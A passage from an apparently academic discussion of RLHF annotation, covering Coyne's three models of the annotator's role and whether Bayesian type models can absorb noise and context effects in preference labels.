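Two consistent annotators can also interpret the same question differently, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, attributes part of the confusion to developers, who rarely decide what role annotators should play. Under the extension model, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to new cases. Under the evidence model, they provide evidence about a fact or about what their community thinks. Under the authority model, they are entitled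 to decide, like a small legislature.

Suppose an annotator finds a joke harmless, thinks that most people would be offended by it, and knows that the developer would ban it. Whether "harmful" is an honest answer depends on the role:

| Role | What her type contains | Honest answer | How to check or combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Her view of what the developer wants | Harmful | Compare with the developer's own labels |
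| Evidence about the community | Her belief about what others think | Harmful | Estimate the share of people who agree |
| Authority | Her own judgement | Harmless | Count a representative sample fairly |

A rule can't make honesty an equilibrium until the developer has settled which of these answers is the honest one. The choice also affects payments, because rewarding agreement can work when annotators are giving evidence about a fact, but under the authority model it would pay a minority to hide its views. Coyne adds that a developer may overrule annotators under the extension model, but under the authority model it may not do so simply because it disagrees with them. That authority requires a random or representative group of annotators and the developer's consent, so a single annotator doesn't have it. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role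 for each.

#### Can a richer type solve the problem?

A defender of the Bayesian model can treat having no opinion as a type. A person of this type gets the same payoff from every outcome, so any report is a best response, even if she reports 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting. The model is then consistent with anything she reports, so it doesn't predict what she will report.

The type can also include noise, if the data can distinguish it from preference. Suppose 75% of labels favour answer A. Perhaps every annotator mildly prefers A and chooses it 75% of the time, or perhaps half always choose A and the other half have no opinion and toss a coin. A Bradley-Terry model gives A the same lead of 1.1 points in both cases. Asking everybody twice would distinguish the two cases, because a person's two labels would match 62.5% of the time in the first and 75% in the second. But Ghafouri and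 colleagues note that most feedback datasets don't repeat questions. Repetition also wouldn't expose an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" in an unintended way.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models exist, but argue that different causes of noise need different remedies. In their view, a developer should discard a label that reflects no opinion and rewrite a question that people misunderstand.

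Context is harder to include. A chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one annotator rated it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The modeller could say that Nature drew a new type each time, but would then have to decide which of the two types the finished model should serve. If the wording of a question helps to create the preference, the developer influences the type by choosing the wording, whereas in Harsanyi's framework Nature draws the types before anyone acts. The modeller could instead give each wording its own prior, but comparing welfare across wordings would then require a standard other than the preferences they create.
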